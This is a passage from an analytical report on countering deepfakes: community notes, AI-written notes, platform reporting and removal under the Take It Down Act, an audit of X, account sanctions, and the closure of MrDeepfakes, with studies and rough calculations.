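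But most of those tweets had tiny audiences, and the researchers set aside posts that become popular days or months later. A viral post can keep spreading for longer because each repost shows it to new followers, some of whom repost it again. In *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024) studied 237,677 posts that contributors had annotated. Posts with a public note took 6.25 hours on average to collect half of the reposts they received in their first 36 hours. But the median public note appeared 18.1 hours after the post, and only 10.1% of all notes became public.

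X has tried to reduce the delay. In November 2025, it tested a new scoring method in response to criticism of slow notes, according to a public comment submitted to the Oversight Board (2025). In July 2026, Musk announced that X would send users direct messages about notes, although Hutchinson (2026) points out in *X will DM users about Community Notes updates* that X already seems to do this. Such messages could reach people who saw a post before its note appeared.

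### Effects on belief and sharing

X's early tests measured how notes affect people who see them. In a survey experiment in April 2022, notes that the program had scored highly made Twitter users about 26% less likely to agree with a misleading claim. Wojcik and colleagues also ran a test on Twitter itself, showing notes to some randomly chosen users. Those users were 25% to 34% less likely to like or retweet the posts than users who weren't shown the notes.

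These results do not show how much less a post spreads overall. Chuai, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?*, compared tweets from before and after notes became public in the United States in October 2022. They used a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = change for tweets with a helpful note − change for comparison tweets

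Compared with other misleading tweets, those with helpful notes got 35.5% fewer retweets after the launch. But tweets that contributors had described as *not* misleading, which had no public notes, showed a similar drop of 39.5%. When the researchers used these tweets as the comparison, the effect was no longer statistically significant, so something else on the platform had probably changed. The notes also took more than two days on average, and even the fastest took 80.2 minutes.

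The later study, also led by Chuai, tracked reposts minute by minute. It matched posts that received a public note with similar posts that did not, and compared them before and after the note appeared. Notes reduced subsequent reposts by 62.0% on average. The reduction grew from 38.6% in the first hour to 68.2% in the twelfth.

| Type of post | Reduction in reposts after the note |
|---|---|
| Note appeared after 4 to 8 hours | 68.0% |
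| Note appeared after 20 to 24 hours | 46.1% |
| Post with a picture, video or other media | 64.4% |
| Post without media | 53.9% |
| Author with fewer followers | 69.2% |
| Author with more followers | 55.8% |

The result for posts with media is encouraging for efforts against deepfakes, but it also covers posts with genuine pictures. Users also deleted 17.3% of posts with a public note, compared with 9.8% of the others. X did not assign the notes at random, so part of the effect could come from events that coincided with them, such as news reports exposing the same fake.

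*Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) contrasts the large reduction with the finding of no effect, but the two are compatible. One study measured reposts after a note appeared, and the other measured a post's total engagement, most of which came earlier. The figures can be combined into a rough estimate for AI videos. If the reposts still to come halve every 6.25 hours, about 13% remain after 18.1 hours:

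0.29 × 0.13 × 0.62 ≈ 0.02

Notes would then prevent about 2% of the reposts of AI videos that contributors had annotated. The true figure could be several times higher, because some notes appear much sooner than the median and some posts keep spreading for days. If the effect stayed the same, notes that appeared immediately on every such video would prevent 62% of reposts.

### Joint annotation of deepfake videos

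A text note under a video does not show viewers which part of the image is suspicious. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Collab*, tested a tool that lets users draw a box around a suspicious part of a video, choose a description such as "unnatural skin" and state how confident they are. The software merges boxes that overlap by at least 40%, giving more weight to those from more confident users, and shows the result to others.

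Ninety people used an imitation of X for seven days. It contained 240 videos, half of them fake. One group used the full tool, a second saw everyone's boxes without merging, and a third could not see other people's boxes. The researchers compared the groups by F1 score, which combines precision (the share of videos marked as fake that really were) and recall (the share of fakes caught):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

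The full tool scored 0.883, the version with unmerged boxes 0.849, and the version with hidden boxes 0.795. Only the difference between the full tool and the hidden-box version was statistically significant. Seeing other people's work therefore probably helped, but the benefit of merging it is uncertain.

People with the full tool drew smaller boxes and used the vague description "mismatch" less often, which suggests that they examined the videos themselves rather than copying one another. One participant in the second group still worried about "not thinking for oneself".

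The scores would probably be lower on a real platform. Participants knew they were looking for suspicious videos, half of the videos were fake, and the researchers chose the confidence threshold that gave the best F1 score. Participants also mostly marked faces, which would not have helped with the fake ruins of Haifa. The experiment did not test whether the boxes change what other viewers believe or share.

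### Professional fact-checkers

Professional fact-checkers can publish a correction without waiting for political opponents to agree. Meta has used their ratings to label posts on Facebook and Instagram, and has used file matching to label near-identical copies. In 2025 it replaced this arrangement in the United States with notes written by users. It still relied on fact-checkers in other countries in June 2025, when the fake Haifa video entered their queue.

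Fact-checkers' main limitation is that some posts are never rated, as happened with that video. A thorough check can take hours or days, and there are few people to do it. Fact-checkers therefore tend to choose plainly false claims over subtler ones, as Chuai and colleagues note. Their own websites also reach a limited audience. In a 2017 study, more than half of American adults had never visited one.

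Corrections by professionals and by users seem to affect beliefs similarly. Wojcik's team found that notes informed readers about as well as journalistic fact-checks had in earlier research. Evidence is mixed on whether ordinary people judge claims as accurately as professionals. Small, politically balanced groups can predict fact-checkers' verdicts on headlines, but in another study even well-informed groups did worse than professionals.

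Users' notes and professional fact-checks differ more in how much people trust them. In surveys, 70% of Republicans and half of all American adults said that fact-checkers were biased. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* cites an experiment in which people of different political views trusted notes more than short flags such as "Checked by fact-checkers". But the flags gave no explanation, so people might have trusted a full explanation by a professional just as much.

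### Notes written by AI

X now lets AI programs propose notes too. *Community-driven API and AI writer design for openly scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the system. A program must first pass tests, including checks for working links and abusive language. It may then propose more notes if raters have found its earlier ones helpful. Human contributors still decide which notes appear, and because their time is limited, the system tries to filter out weak proposals before anyone rates them. In an evaluation from June 2026, AI notes added to the work of human writers rather than replacing it.

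AI writers have quickly become a large part of X's Community Notes programme. Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker* links to a report that eight bots write half of the notes. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) reports that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the programme. Users therefore have less control over which posts get a proposed note than the programme's name suggests, although they keep the final vote.

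AI note writers could shorten the eleven hours before a deepfake gets its first note, but people would still need time to rate it. They may also miss the most convincing fakes, because general AI models often fail to recognise them. They could do better by searching for the original photo or for reports of the supposed event, but DiResta found that many websites restrict bots.

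## Removal after a report

Community notes leave a post online, so they do little for the victim of an intimate deepfake. Deleting the post stops further views, but platforms often act only after somebody reports a picture, and many reports stall before any employee sees them. Since May 2026, the US Take It Down Act has given platforms a deadline for removing intimate images, but platforms judge political deepfakes by their own rules.

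### From the report form to a decision

Suppose the angry resident posts a nude deepfake of Ruth Haldane. Haldane has to learn that it exists, find the platform's reporting form, identify the post and explain that she did not consent. Software ranks her report against many others, and an employee may look at it if it ranks high enough. The employee compares the post with the platform's rules and decides whether to delete it. Haldane has to repeat this on every platform where she finds a copy.

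In *Mapping the Burden*, a Harvard white paper, Harlan, Jo and Crockett followed the reporting steps on Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, Reddit, X and Google Search between February and May 2026. The right option could be hard to find. Reddit lists non-consensual intimate media as a main category, but Facebook and Instagram put it under headings such as "Adult content". Snapchat's main option is for people whose nudes someone has leaked or threatened to leak, which does not quite fit an AI-generated image. Snapchat also asks victims to report the same post both in the app and on a web form.

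After reporting content, victims mostly wait. None of the seven services gave a clear timeline or a way to ask questions. Harlan and colleagues cite a 2022 study by the British charity Refuge, in which more than half of the people who had reported intimate image abuse got no response from the platform. About 41% had reported content more than three times hoping for a reply.

Reports are also hard to review because a picture does not show whether its subject consented. X allows consensual nudity, so its reviewers have to work out whether a nude picture is a deepfake, a leaked photo or something its subject posted willingly. Meta uses a simpler test for non-commercial nude images. It accepts a report from the person shown as enough to establish that they did not consent.

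On TikTok and X, a reported picture disappears from the feed of the person who reported it but stays visible to everyone else during the review. That person could easily think the platform had deleted it. The other companies do not explain what happens to a reported picture during review. Harlan and colleagues recommend immediately hiding reported intimate images from everyone and restoring them if the report turns out to be wrong.

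Platforms publish little about the results. Reddit received 137,536 reports of non-consensual intimate media in the first half of 2025 and acted on 49.7% of them. This percentage is not the share of abusive images that Reddit removed, because the remaining reports may include mistaken ones and the figure excludes images that nobody reported. Many victims never report because the process is so distressing.

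### The audit of X

A test on X suggests that whether a reported post is removed can depend on which form the reporter uses. Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, used AI to make nude pictures of five women who do not exist. They posted each picture once from each of ten new accounts, then reported half of the 50 posts for infringing the reporter's copyright and half for showing the reporter nude without her consent.

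| | Copyright reports | Nudity reports |
|---|---|---|
| Posts reported | 25 | 25 |
| Posts removed within three weeks | 25 | 0 |
| Average time to removal | 20.3 hours | – |
| Posting accounts suspended | 5 of 5, temporarily | 0 of 5 |

X removed every picture reported for copyright infringement within 25 hours, the fastest in about 13. It took no visible action on the nudity reports, although its policy promised to immediately and permanently suspend anyone who posted such pictures.

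Qiwei and colleagues attribute the difference to the law. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) requires platforms to remove infringing material promptly after a valid notice, but in 2024 no federal law required X to remove an intimate image of an adult. Section 230 generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so X faced little legal risk if it left such an image up.

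The result fits this explanation but does not prove it, because the reports differed in other ways too. The copyright form required a link to the original picture, which X could compare with the reported one. The nudity form required official identification, and X had to judge consent. The copyright message was also longer, because X had requested more information when the researchers tried a short one.

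The 25-to-0 difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the audit was smaller than it looks. It used only five pictures, and X removed all the copyright-reported copies of each picture within minutes of each other, so it probably handled them as a group. All five invented women were young and white. The posts averaged about eight views, so the audit cannot show how X treats a picture that is spreading fast.

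In a check before the main test, the researchers found that a successful report did not remove other copies of the picture, even when the same account had posted it twice.

Copyright is a poor remedy for most victims of deepfakes. The photographer usually owns the rights to a photo, so Haldane would have a claim to the school-fair picture only if she had taken it herself. X also gives the complainant's name and street address to the person who posted the picture, and few people would want someone who is harassing them to have those details.

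The study raised ethical problems. The researchers published sexual deepfakes and used copyright notices for a purpose the law was not written for, and nobody at X had agreed to take part. Their university's review board classified the work as "not regulated" because it technically involved no human subjects. To limit the harm, they used face recognition and reverse image searches to check that the women in the images did not resemble real people, and did not promote the posts. They avoided Reddit, where volunteer moderators would have had to look at the pictures. The 25 copyright notices added very little to the more than 150,000 that X receives a year.

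The audit took place before the Take It Down Act became law, so X may now treat nudity reports differently. X has since added an option to its reporting form for requests under the Act.

### What the Take It Down Act requires

The Act has a criminal part for people who publish intimate images and a separate part for platforms. Someone who knowingly publishes a realistic sexual deepfake of an adult without consent faces up to two years in prison if they meant to cause harm or did cause it, unless the deepfake is a matter of public concern. The maximum is three years if the victim is a minor. Threatening to publish such a deepfake is also a crime.

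The duties for platforms apply to public websites and apps that mainly host users' content, and to sites that regularly publish intimate images without consent. Email services and broadband providers are exempt. According to the text of the Act, a valid request must be in writing and include:

- the signature of the person shown, or of somebody acting for them;
- enough information to find the picture;
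- a short statement that the person believes in good faith that the picture is non-consensual;
- contact details.

The platform then has to remove the picture "as soon as possible", and within 48 hours. In the same period, it must make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. If X follows this rule, a victim should no longer have to report each identical copy on X. She still has to send a separate request to each platform, unless the platforms share hash lists, and a newly generated picture of her would need its own request.

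The removal duty seems to cover deepfakes, though this is not entirely certain. Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) notes that the criminal part mentions "intimate visual depictions" and "digital forgeries" separately, while the removal part mentions only "intimate visual depictions." A court could infer that Congress left deepfakes out of the removal duty. But the Act defines a digital forgery as an intimate visual depiction made with technology, which suggests that the removal part covers deepfakes too. Many platforms already accept reports of deepfakes.

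Companies may also argue that Section 230 still protects them. The Act has no provision on how the two laws interact, so a court may have to decide.

### Forty-eight hours and a viral picture

In January 2024, sexual deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X, and one post reportedly got 47 million views. A rough calculation shows how quickly a platform would have to act to prevent most of such an audience. Suppose that the views still to come halve every 6.25 hours, like the reposts in the study by Chuai and colleagues, and that a post would get 47 million in total:

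share of views prevented = 0.5^(hours until removal ÷ 6.25)

| Removal after | Share of views prevented | Views prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 42 million |
| 6 hours | 51% | 24 million |
| 20 hours | 11% | 5 million |
| 48 hours | 0.5% | 0.2 million |

Copyright reports in the X audit led to removal in about 20 hours on average. A platform that took the full 48 hours would prevent almost none of the views, even if the victim sent her request as soon as the picture appeared.

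The calculation underestimates the value of late removal for someone like Haldane. A nude deepfake can hurt her whenever a colleague or relative finds it, perhaps by searching for her name a year later. Deleting it after two days still prevents those later discoveries, although the initial audience has already seen it. But a 48-hour limit does little to stop a picture from going viral. Platforms could reduce the damage by hiding reported pictures while reviewing them, as Harlan and colleagues suggest.

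Harlan and colleagues note that an amendment to Britain's Crime and Policing Bill would also give companies 48 hours.

### Free-speech objections

Critics fear that platforms will remove lawful pictures because the Act makes it risky to leave them up. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that, unlike copyright law, the Act gives the person who posted a picture no formal way to contest the request or have the picture restored. The Act also protects platforms from claims if they remove a lawful picture in good faith. Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, calls the law "a weapon of mass censorship" but acknowledges that intimate image abuse is a serious harm.

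The penalties show why the critics are worried. A violation can cost a platform up to $53,088. Suppose that wrongly removing a picture costs the company $100 in complaints and lost goodwill. If a fine were certain, removal would be the cheaper choice whenever the chance that the request was justified exceeded:

100 ÷ (100 + 53,088) ≈ 0.2%

A company that thought this way would remove nearly everything without reviewing it. But if the FTC, which enforces the platforms' duties, punished only one failure in 1,000, the expected fine would be $53 and the threshold would rise to about 65%. The company would then ignore many justified requests. The Act's effect therefore depends heavily on how often the FTC enforces it.

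Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, told Indicator that the Act creates a "shoot first, ask questions never" dynamic. She worries that people will use the law against transgender people, sex workers who willingly post pictures of themselves, and political speech that the government dislikes. President Trump told Congress that he would use the law for himself too. Pfefferkorn also expects the FTC to be more lenient towards companies close to the administration, particularly X.

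Some advocates for victims share part of this concern. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which runs a helpline for victims of intimate image abuse, warned that the Act has no safeguards against false complaints.

Supporters can reply that the Act covers only intimate images, a much narrower category than offensive or false speech. The highest courts of six states have upheld state laws against publishing such images without consent. Those laws did not include a removal duty, so the rulings support the criminal part of the Act more than its removal duty. Harlan and colleagues also argue that leaving real abuse online does far more harm than temporarily removing a lawful picture. Their argument depends on the removal being temporary, but the Act does not require platforms to offer an appeal. Requiring one would answer much of the criticism without slowing removal.

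Meta's figures show that platforms make many mistakes with nudity. From October to December 2025, users appealed against 894,000 of Meta's decisions on adult nudity and sexual activity, and Meta later restored 750,000 of the items, or 84%. People are more likely to appeal when they think they are right, so the error rate for all decisions is probably much lower. The figures cover ordinary nudity as well as intimate image abuse, and predate the 48-hour duty. Still, they suggest that appeals can correct many wrong removals.

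### Enforcement since May 2026

Shortly before the deadline, the FTC wrote to 15 companies, including Alphabet, Apple, Meta, TikTok and X, reminding them of their duties. It also warned 12 nudify websites that month, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026). In its template for the warnings, the FTC objects that the sites offer no way to request removal, but adds that the letter is not a formal finding that they broke the law. In September, the FTC asked victims to complain if a platform had not acted after 48 hours (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026).

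Courts have begun to apply the criminal part of the Take It Down Act. Cole (2026), in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, reports that James Strahler received 15 years in prison for crimes involving real and AI-generated sexual images and threats of violence against numerous victims. The Act allows at most three years for a single offence, so his sentence must reflect several offences or other laws. The US Department of Justice reports in *International law enforcement operation leads to seizure of websites* (2026) that it has also seized websites that published intimate images, including two in October.

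It is harder to tell whether ordinary platforms meet the 48-hour limit. Indicator checked 16 platforms three times between 12 and 19 May and found some way to report sexual deepfakes on all of them except Apple's App Store. Some forms were hard to find, and Bluesky did not seem to accept reports from people without an account. Adverts for paid removal services can also push the free forms down the search results.

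Neither Indicator nor Harlan and colleagues tested whether a request leads to removal. Axios' *What's next for the nation's first AI deepfakes law* (2026) reports that companies disclose little about how they decide on requests, and that advocates expect lawsuits to be necessary. Tech Policy Press warns that the Act's vague requirements let companies do the minimum.

Repeating the X audit would provide better evidence, but the same design might no longer work. The Act protects identifiable people, so a platform could argue that it need not remove pictures of women who do not exist. Researchers could use deepfakes of consenting volunteers instead, but somebody might save and spread them.

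### The Scottish councillor

Victims of political deepfakes may wait much longer for a decision. The Scottish councillor and one other person reported the fake video of her, but Meta's systems sent neither report to a human reviewer. Both appealed, and again no employee looked at the video. The other person then took the case to the Oversight Board, which ordered the video's removal in September 2026, ten months after it appeared.

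The post drew about 5,000 views, over 50 comments and more than ten shares. That is a small audience by Facebook's standards, but it could include many of a local politician's voters. The Board noted that local politicians often lack the resources to respond effectively.

The Board ordered removal because of hate speech, not because the video was fake. In the video, the councillor seems to say that refugees are welcome "even if they rape our women". Most members concluded that this accused refugees as a group of serious crimes, which Meta's rules on hateful conduct forbid. A minority thought the video attacked the councillor's supposed views rather than refugees, and that platforms should be slower to remove political speech.

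Most members thought deception alone did not justify removal and preferred a label. A minority would have removed the video as misinformation even if it had not been hateful, partly because the possible harm was so serious. The bullying rules did not help the councillor either, since they give elected officials less protection than private individuals.

Labelling a political post instead of removing it lets viewers still see and discuss it, and a genuine video wrongly labelled as fake stays online. But labelling works only if the label appears early and people take it into account. Meta never labelled the councillor's video, and Clark and Lewandowsky's experiment with a fake bribery confession showed that even a clear warning may not be enough. Removal doesn't depend on viewers heeding a warning, but wrongly removing a video does more harm than wrongly labelling it, especially shortly before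 an election.

The picture of Haldane taking a bribe would therefore probably stay on Facebook. It depicts one politician as corrupt and does not attack refugees or any other protected group, so the Board's reason for removing the Scottish video would not apply. Under the majority's approach, Meta might add a High Risk AI label if someone there read Haldane's report.

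## Sanctions on accounts and closure of sites

If a platform deletes the fake picture of Ruth Haldane, the angry resident can generate another and post it an hour later. The platform can instead sanction his account by limiting its reach, stopping its income or banning it. A site that specialises in deepfakes can also close. Sanctions often reduce what the targeted accounts post, but there is much less evidence that they reduce the total posted. Other accounts and sites can take over. After the best-known site for sexual deepfakes closed in 2025, posting rose on three others.

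### From a strike to a ban

Platforms usually start with a mild penalty and increase it if a user breaks the rules again. In March 2021, for example, Twitter introduced a "five strikes" policy for medical misinformation, with increasingly severe warnings that ended in a ban.

| Sanction | What it is meant to change |
|---|---|
| Strike or warning | How much the poster expects the next violation to cost |
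| Lost reach | The audience for the poster's next posts |
| Lost income | The profit from posting |
| Temporary suspension | The poster's ability to post for some days or weeks |
| Permanent ban | The poster's ability to post at all, unless they return with another account |
| Closure of a site | The place where many posters find an audience and one another |

None of these undoes the views that the first fake has already had. Their value lies in the fakes that the person would have posted next. For a ban, roughly:

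fakes prevented = fakes per day × days until the poster returns

Suppose someone posts ten fakes a day and needs a month to build up a new account. A ban then prevents about 300 fakes. Haldane's resident may post one fake a year and can open a free account in minutes, so banning him prevents almost none.

Bans should therefore work best when misinformation comes from a few prolific posters whose accounts are hard to replace. *One Year of COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation on Twitter* found that a small number of repeat spreaders played key roles, and *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation* describes repeat offenders with hundreds of thousands or even millions of followers. Deepfakes fit this pattern less well, since the accounts that post the most of them tend to have few followers.

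Losing income matters only to people who earn something from their posts. Suppose that a creator makes $100 every two weeks from honest posts and could make an extra $60 with one fake war video. A 90-day suspension of payments would cost about six payouts, or $600. The fake is a bad bet if the chance of getting caught is above:

60 ÷ 600 = 10%

The threat of suspension won't deter people who earn money only from fakes. If they stopped, they would lose the same income that a suspension would take away, so they may as well carry on until the platform catches them. Suspending them can still cut off their payments.

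A severe penalty also achieves little if the platform rarely applies it. In the 2024 audit with AI-made nudes, X suspended none of the accounts reported for nudity, although the penalty in its policy was permanent suspension.

### X's penalty for undisclosed war videos

On 3 March 2026, during the war with Iran, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced a penalty for creators who post AI-generated videos of armed conflict without disclosing that they used AI. They lose their share of X's revenue for 90 days, and permanently if they do it again. X replaced its revenue-sharing programme in September, but X's *Original Content Rewards Program* contains the same rule.

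Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators* (2026) points out that X's rule covers only creators in the payment programme and only videos of armed conflict. The rule also leaves the video online, and 404 Media's *X Will Stop Paying People for Sharing Unlabeled AI-Generated War Footage* (2026) notes that accounts may go on sharing such footage. To find violations, X relies on community notes, which often arrive late or never, and on metadata or other signals from AI tools, which often disappear before anyone uploads the file.

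Evading the penalty with a new account would be difficult because joining the programme requires a paid subscription, 500 verified followers, an identity check and at least 500,000 timeline views from verified users within 90 days. But some people steal existing accounts. Bier said X had found a man in Pakistan who managed 31 accounts that posted AI war videos, according to The Express Tribune's *X suspends revenue sharing for undisclosed AI war videos* (2026). All 31 were hacked, and their usernames had changed on 27 February to "Iran War Monitor" or similar.

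Evidence on how X applies the rule comes mainly from its first two weeks. X did not answer when journalists asked how many accounts had lost their income, according to AFP's *AI fakes about Iran-US war swirl on X despite policy crackdown* (2026). AFP's fact-checkers continued to find AI fakes about the war, many of them from accounts with paid blue checkmarks. One such account posted an AI video of Dubai's Burj Khalifa in flames and ignored Bier's request to label it. The video stayed up and got more than two million views. Joe Bodnar of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies disinformation, said the rule did not seem to have deterred creators.

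These examples show that many fakes got past the rule, but not whether the rule reduced their number. Two weeks is also a short time for creators to notice that others have lost money. Researchers told AFP that a vast number of users who post AI content are outside the payment programme, so even strict enforcement would not affect them.

Another of X's rules may matter more for deepfakes in general. A post on any subject earns nothing in the programme if it is misleading or has a helpful community note. Files that someone has downloaded and re-uploaded also earn nothing, unless that person made them. This removes one reason to copy a successful fake, but only for people whom X pays.

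### Penalties on Facebook and YouTube

Meta tells users that failing to disclose realistic AI video or audio "may result in penalties", but creators can hardly take a penalty into account if they don't know what it is. The Oversight Board wants Meta to publish the details.

Meta may also refuse payment for content flagged as misinformation, and it restricts income from posts about tragedy and conflict, including damage to property. The page behind the fake Haifa video was still eligible for payments.

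Meta removed that page because of its administrators' behaviour, not because of the video. The Oversight Board argued that enforcing the rules on behaviour accurately could have prevented the harm, whereas measures aimed at individual posts often fail. Under this approach, Meta can act against a false identity or a hacked account without proving that a video is fake. The approach would not catch the resident, who posts under his own name in his own town's group.

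In the Scottish councillor's case, the Oversight Board called for heavier penalties for repeatedly sharing deceptive AI content. It published a second ruling the same day, about an AI video mocking a young Muslim campaigner. Constantin (2026), in *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*, reports that the Board made nine recommendations across the two cases and gave Meta 60 days to respond.

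Heavier penalties for repeat sharers would help most if Meta reliably recorded earlier offences. In the councillor's case, no employee looked at the video until the Board took it up, so the person who posted it would have had no strike on record.

One of YouTube's income rules bars payment for AI content made from generic templates that looks mass-produced and adds nothing original. This may discourage people from filling a channel with near-identical war clips, but it does not address a single, carefully made deepfake.

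### Twitter's suspensions of January 2021

The best-known evidence on mass bans concerns misinformation in general and predates today's image and video generators. On 8 January 2021, two days after the attack on the US Capitol, Twitter suspended about 70,000 accounts, including Donald Trump's.

McCabe and colleagues studied the aftermath in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. Buntain and Snegovaya (2025), in *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users*, report that McCabe's team found that users who had followed the suspended accounts shared less misinformation afterwards. In the team's panel of users, the number who shared content from the QAnon conspiracy movement fell from about 650 to about 200 within two weeks. It is hard to tell how much of this the suspensions caused, because the attack, the news coverage and the change of president all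 came at about the same time.

Some users also left. Buntain and Snegovaya tracked 1,778 Twitter accounts belonging to people who had answered a survey before the suspensions. By April 2022, 443 of the accounts were no longer active, and conservatives were more likely to be among them. The news people shared became more politically extreme immediately after the suspensions, then moved back towards the centre over the following year.

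A longer study found that other accounts took the place of those sanctioned. In *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Broniatowski, Zhong and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 400 million tweets about COVID-19 vaccines. They sorted accounts into 25 communities whose members often retweeted one another, and used earlier data to forecast each community's share of the tweets.

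The community around Trump's account shrank, with an odds ratio of 0.14 compared with the forecast, which would turn a forecast share of 10% into about 1.5%. But two other right-wing communities, of influencers and commentators, grew. From March 2021, their odds ratios were 3.58 and 2.74, which would turn a forecast share of 10% into about 28% and 23%. They also got more retweets per follower, and the websites they linked to became less reliable.

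Part of the growth is automatic, because when one community's share falls, the others' shares must rise, but this does not explain the extra retweets per follower. The vaccine rollout may have affected the communities differently, so Broniatowski and colleagues describe their results as associations and do not conclude that the suspensions caused the growth. The two findings can both be true, since followers of the suspended accounts may have shared less misinformation in the short term while related communities became more active over the next two years.

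These results may not carry over to deepfakes, for several reasons. Many of Trump's followers wanted to hear from Trump in particular, and no new account could replace him. A deepfake depends much less on who posts it, since anyone can save the fake Haifa video and upload it again. The studies by Broniatowski and by Buntain also relied heavily on links to websites, so a fake picture without a link would barely have registered in them. Twitter also suspended the 70,000 accounts all at once, whereas platforms usually suspend a few at a time.

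### The closure of MrDeepfakes

MrDeepfakes was created as a result of Reddit's 2018 ban on r/deepfakes, a forum where people shared face-swapped pornography, and opened a week later. Its operators shut it down on 5 May 2025, saying that a "critical service provider" had permanently withdrawn its service. The US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act on 28 April, but nobody has confirmed that the Act led the provider to withdraw.

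Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, examined what happened next on three other sites. One was 4chan, an anonymous forum with little moderation. They called the other two Website A and Website B to avoid sending them visitors. They counted weekly posts from November 2024 to September 2025. On Websites A and B, they also counted new contributors, meaning people who had not posted there in the previous two months.

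A simple comparison of posts before and after the closure could mislead, because a site might have been growing anyway. The researchers therefore used a method called synthetic control. For each deepfake section, they took other pornographic sections of the same site and calculated a weighted average that closely matched the deepfake section's activity before 28 April:

expected posts = w₁ × posts in section 1 + w₂ × posts in section 2 + …

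The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. They stay the same after 28 April, so the weighted average estimates how many posts the deepfake section would have had without the vote and the closure. Suppose a deepfake section had 100 posts a week, and an equal mix of two sections with 80 and 120 posts matched it. If those two later rise to 90 and 130, the expected number is 110. If the deepfake section gets 150, the estimated effect is 40 posts a week.

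To check whether chance could produce such a gap, the researchers repeated the calculation for the comparison sections, pretending that each one was the deepfake section. For every section they computed:

ratio = average squared gap after 28 April ÷ average squared gap before

A high ratio means the average fitted well at first and badly later. If the deepfake section has the highest ratio among the 27 sections, the p-value is 1 ÷ 27, or about 0.037.

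| Section | Measure | Average weekly difference from expected | Rank of ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | New contributors | +111 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +103 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | New contributors | +11 | 1 of 56 | 0.018 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
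| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −65 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, "Adult Requests" | Posts | +3,294 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |

The increase on Website A was large relative to its deepfake section's average of roughly 1,500 posts a week over the whole period. On Website B, the increase was 103 posts, against an average of about 900. Website B's "Fakes" and "Celebrities" categories showed no significant change.

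The 4chan figure covers all posts, including replies, in a section where people ask for sexual images. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read the opening posts of 1,000 threads and found that 86.1% asked for sexual deepfakes, often of a girlfriend, wife, colleague or classmate. There were about 12 posts per thread, so if that ratio held, 3,294 extra posts a week would mean about 280 extra threads, about 240 of them asking for sexual deepfakes.

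### What may have caused the rise

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the vote and the closure moved activity to other sites instead of suppressing it. Their data are good evidence against suppression, because none of the seven measures fell significantly. The evidence that the two events caused the increases is weaker.

The vote and the closure came a week apart, so the researchers cannot separate their effects. On Website A, posting began to diverge from the expected level in mid-March, well before either event. When the researchers moved the starting date to 16 March, a deadline for sites under Britain's Online Safety Act, the ratio for posts rose from 79 to 635. The data therefore fit a change in March better than one in late April. Users may have anticipated the American law or reacted to the British one, or the cause may have been something unrelated.

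An incident took all of 4chan offline from 14 to 25 April. The comparison sections went down too, which makes them a better control, but users may have returned to some sections faster than to others. The comparison also covers only ten sections. The lowest p-value the test can produce is therefore 0.1, since a section chosen at random would rank first one time in ten. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro treat this value as significant because no lower one was possible, but it misses the usual threshold of 0.05.

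Another possible cause is the growth of AI pornography in general. The comparison sections were mostly ordinary genres, so ranking first among them would not rule out a boom in AI images that was already under way. Website B's "AI-generated" category can also include pictures of people who don't exist. The "Fakes" category, which is for pictures altered to look like someone else, kept growing at about the expected rate. But users may have changed how they tagged their posts, so this isn't clear evidence either.

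The numbers also seem too large for simple relocation. An earlier count found 48,734 posts on MrDeepfakes, which over seven years is about 134 a week:

48,734 ÷ (7 × 52) ≈ 134

Website A alone gained more than five times as many. MrDeepfakes may have been busier in its last months, and the sites may define a post differently. Still, much of the increase probably came from people who had not been posting on MrDeepfakes, or from people who now posted more often. The researchers did not track individual users from one site to another, so they could not confirm this.

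The study also cannot show whether the Act's removal duty works, because that duty began in May 2026, almost eight months after the data end. During the study, the law could deter people only through the threat of prosecution. Repeating the analysis around May 2026 would test the duty better, but the duty might have little effect on these sites. Website A does not seem to honour removal requests, and its records suggest it is hosted in Belize. Posts on 4chan disappear automatically within days, often before anyone could process a request.

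### Displacement and audience

Other closures have had similar results. In 2018, two large sites for sex advertising shut down soon after the US Congress passed two laws against online sex trafficking. Within months, advertisements and visits increased on foreign sites beyond the reach of American law, according to research that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite. Cutting off money can fail in the same way. When mainstream payment companies withdrew from Civitai, the marketplace for custom image generators, it turned to cryptocurrency.

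Displacement doesn't necessarily cancel out the benefit of a ban, because the new site may have a smaller audience. In simplified form:

share of views prevented = 1 − (share of posts that move × relative audience on the new site)

If 80% of the posts move to a site where each gets a quarter as many views, the ban prevents 80% of the views. If every post moves and gets as many views as before, the ban prevents none.

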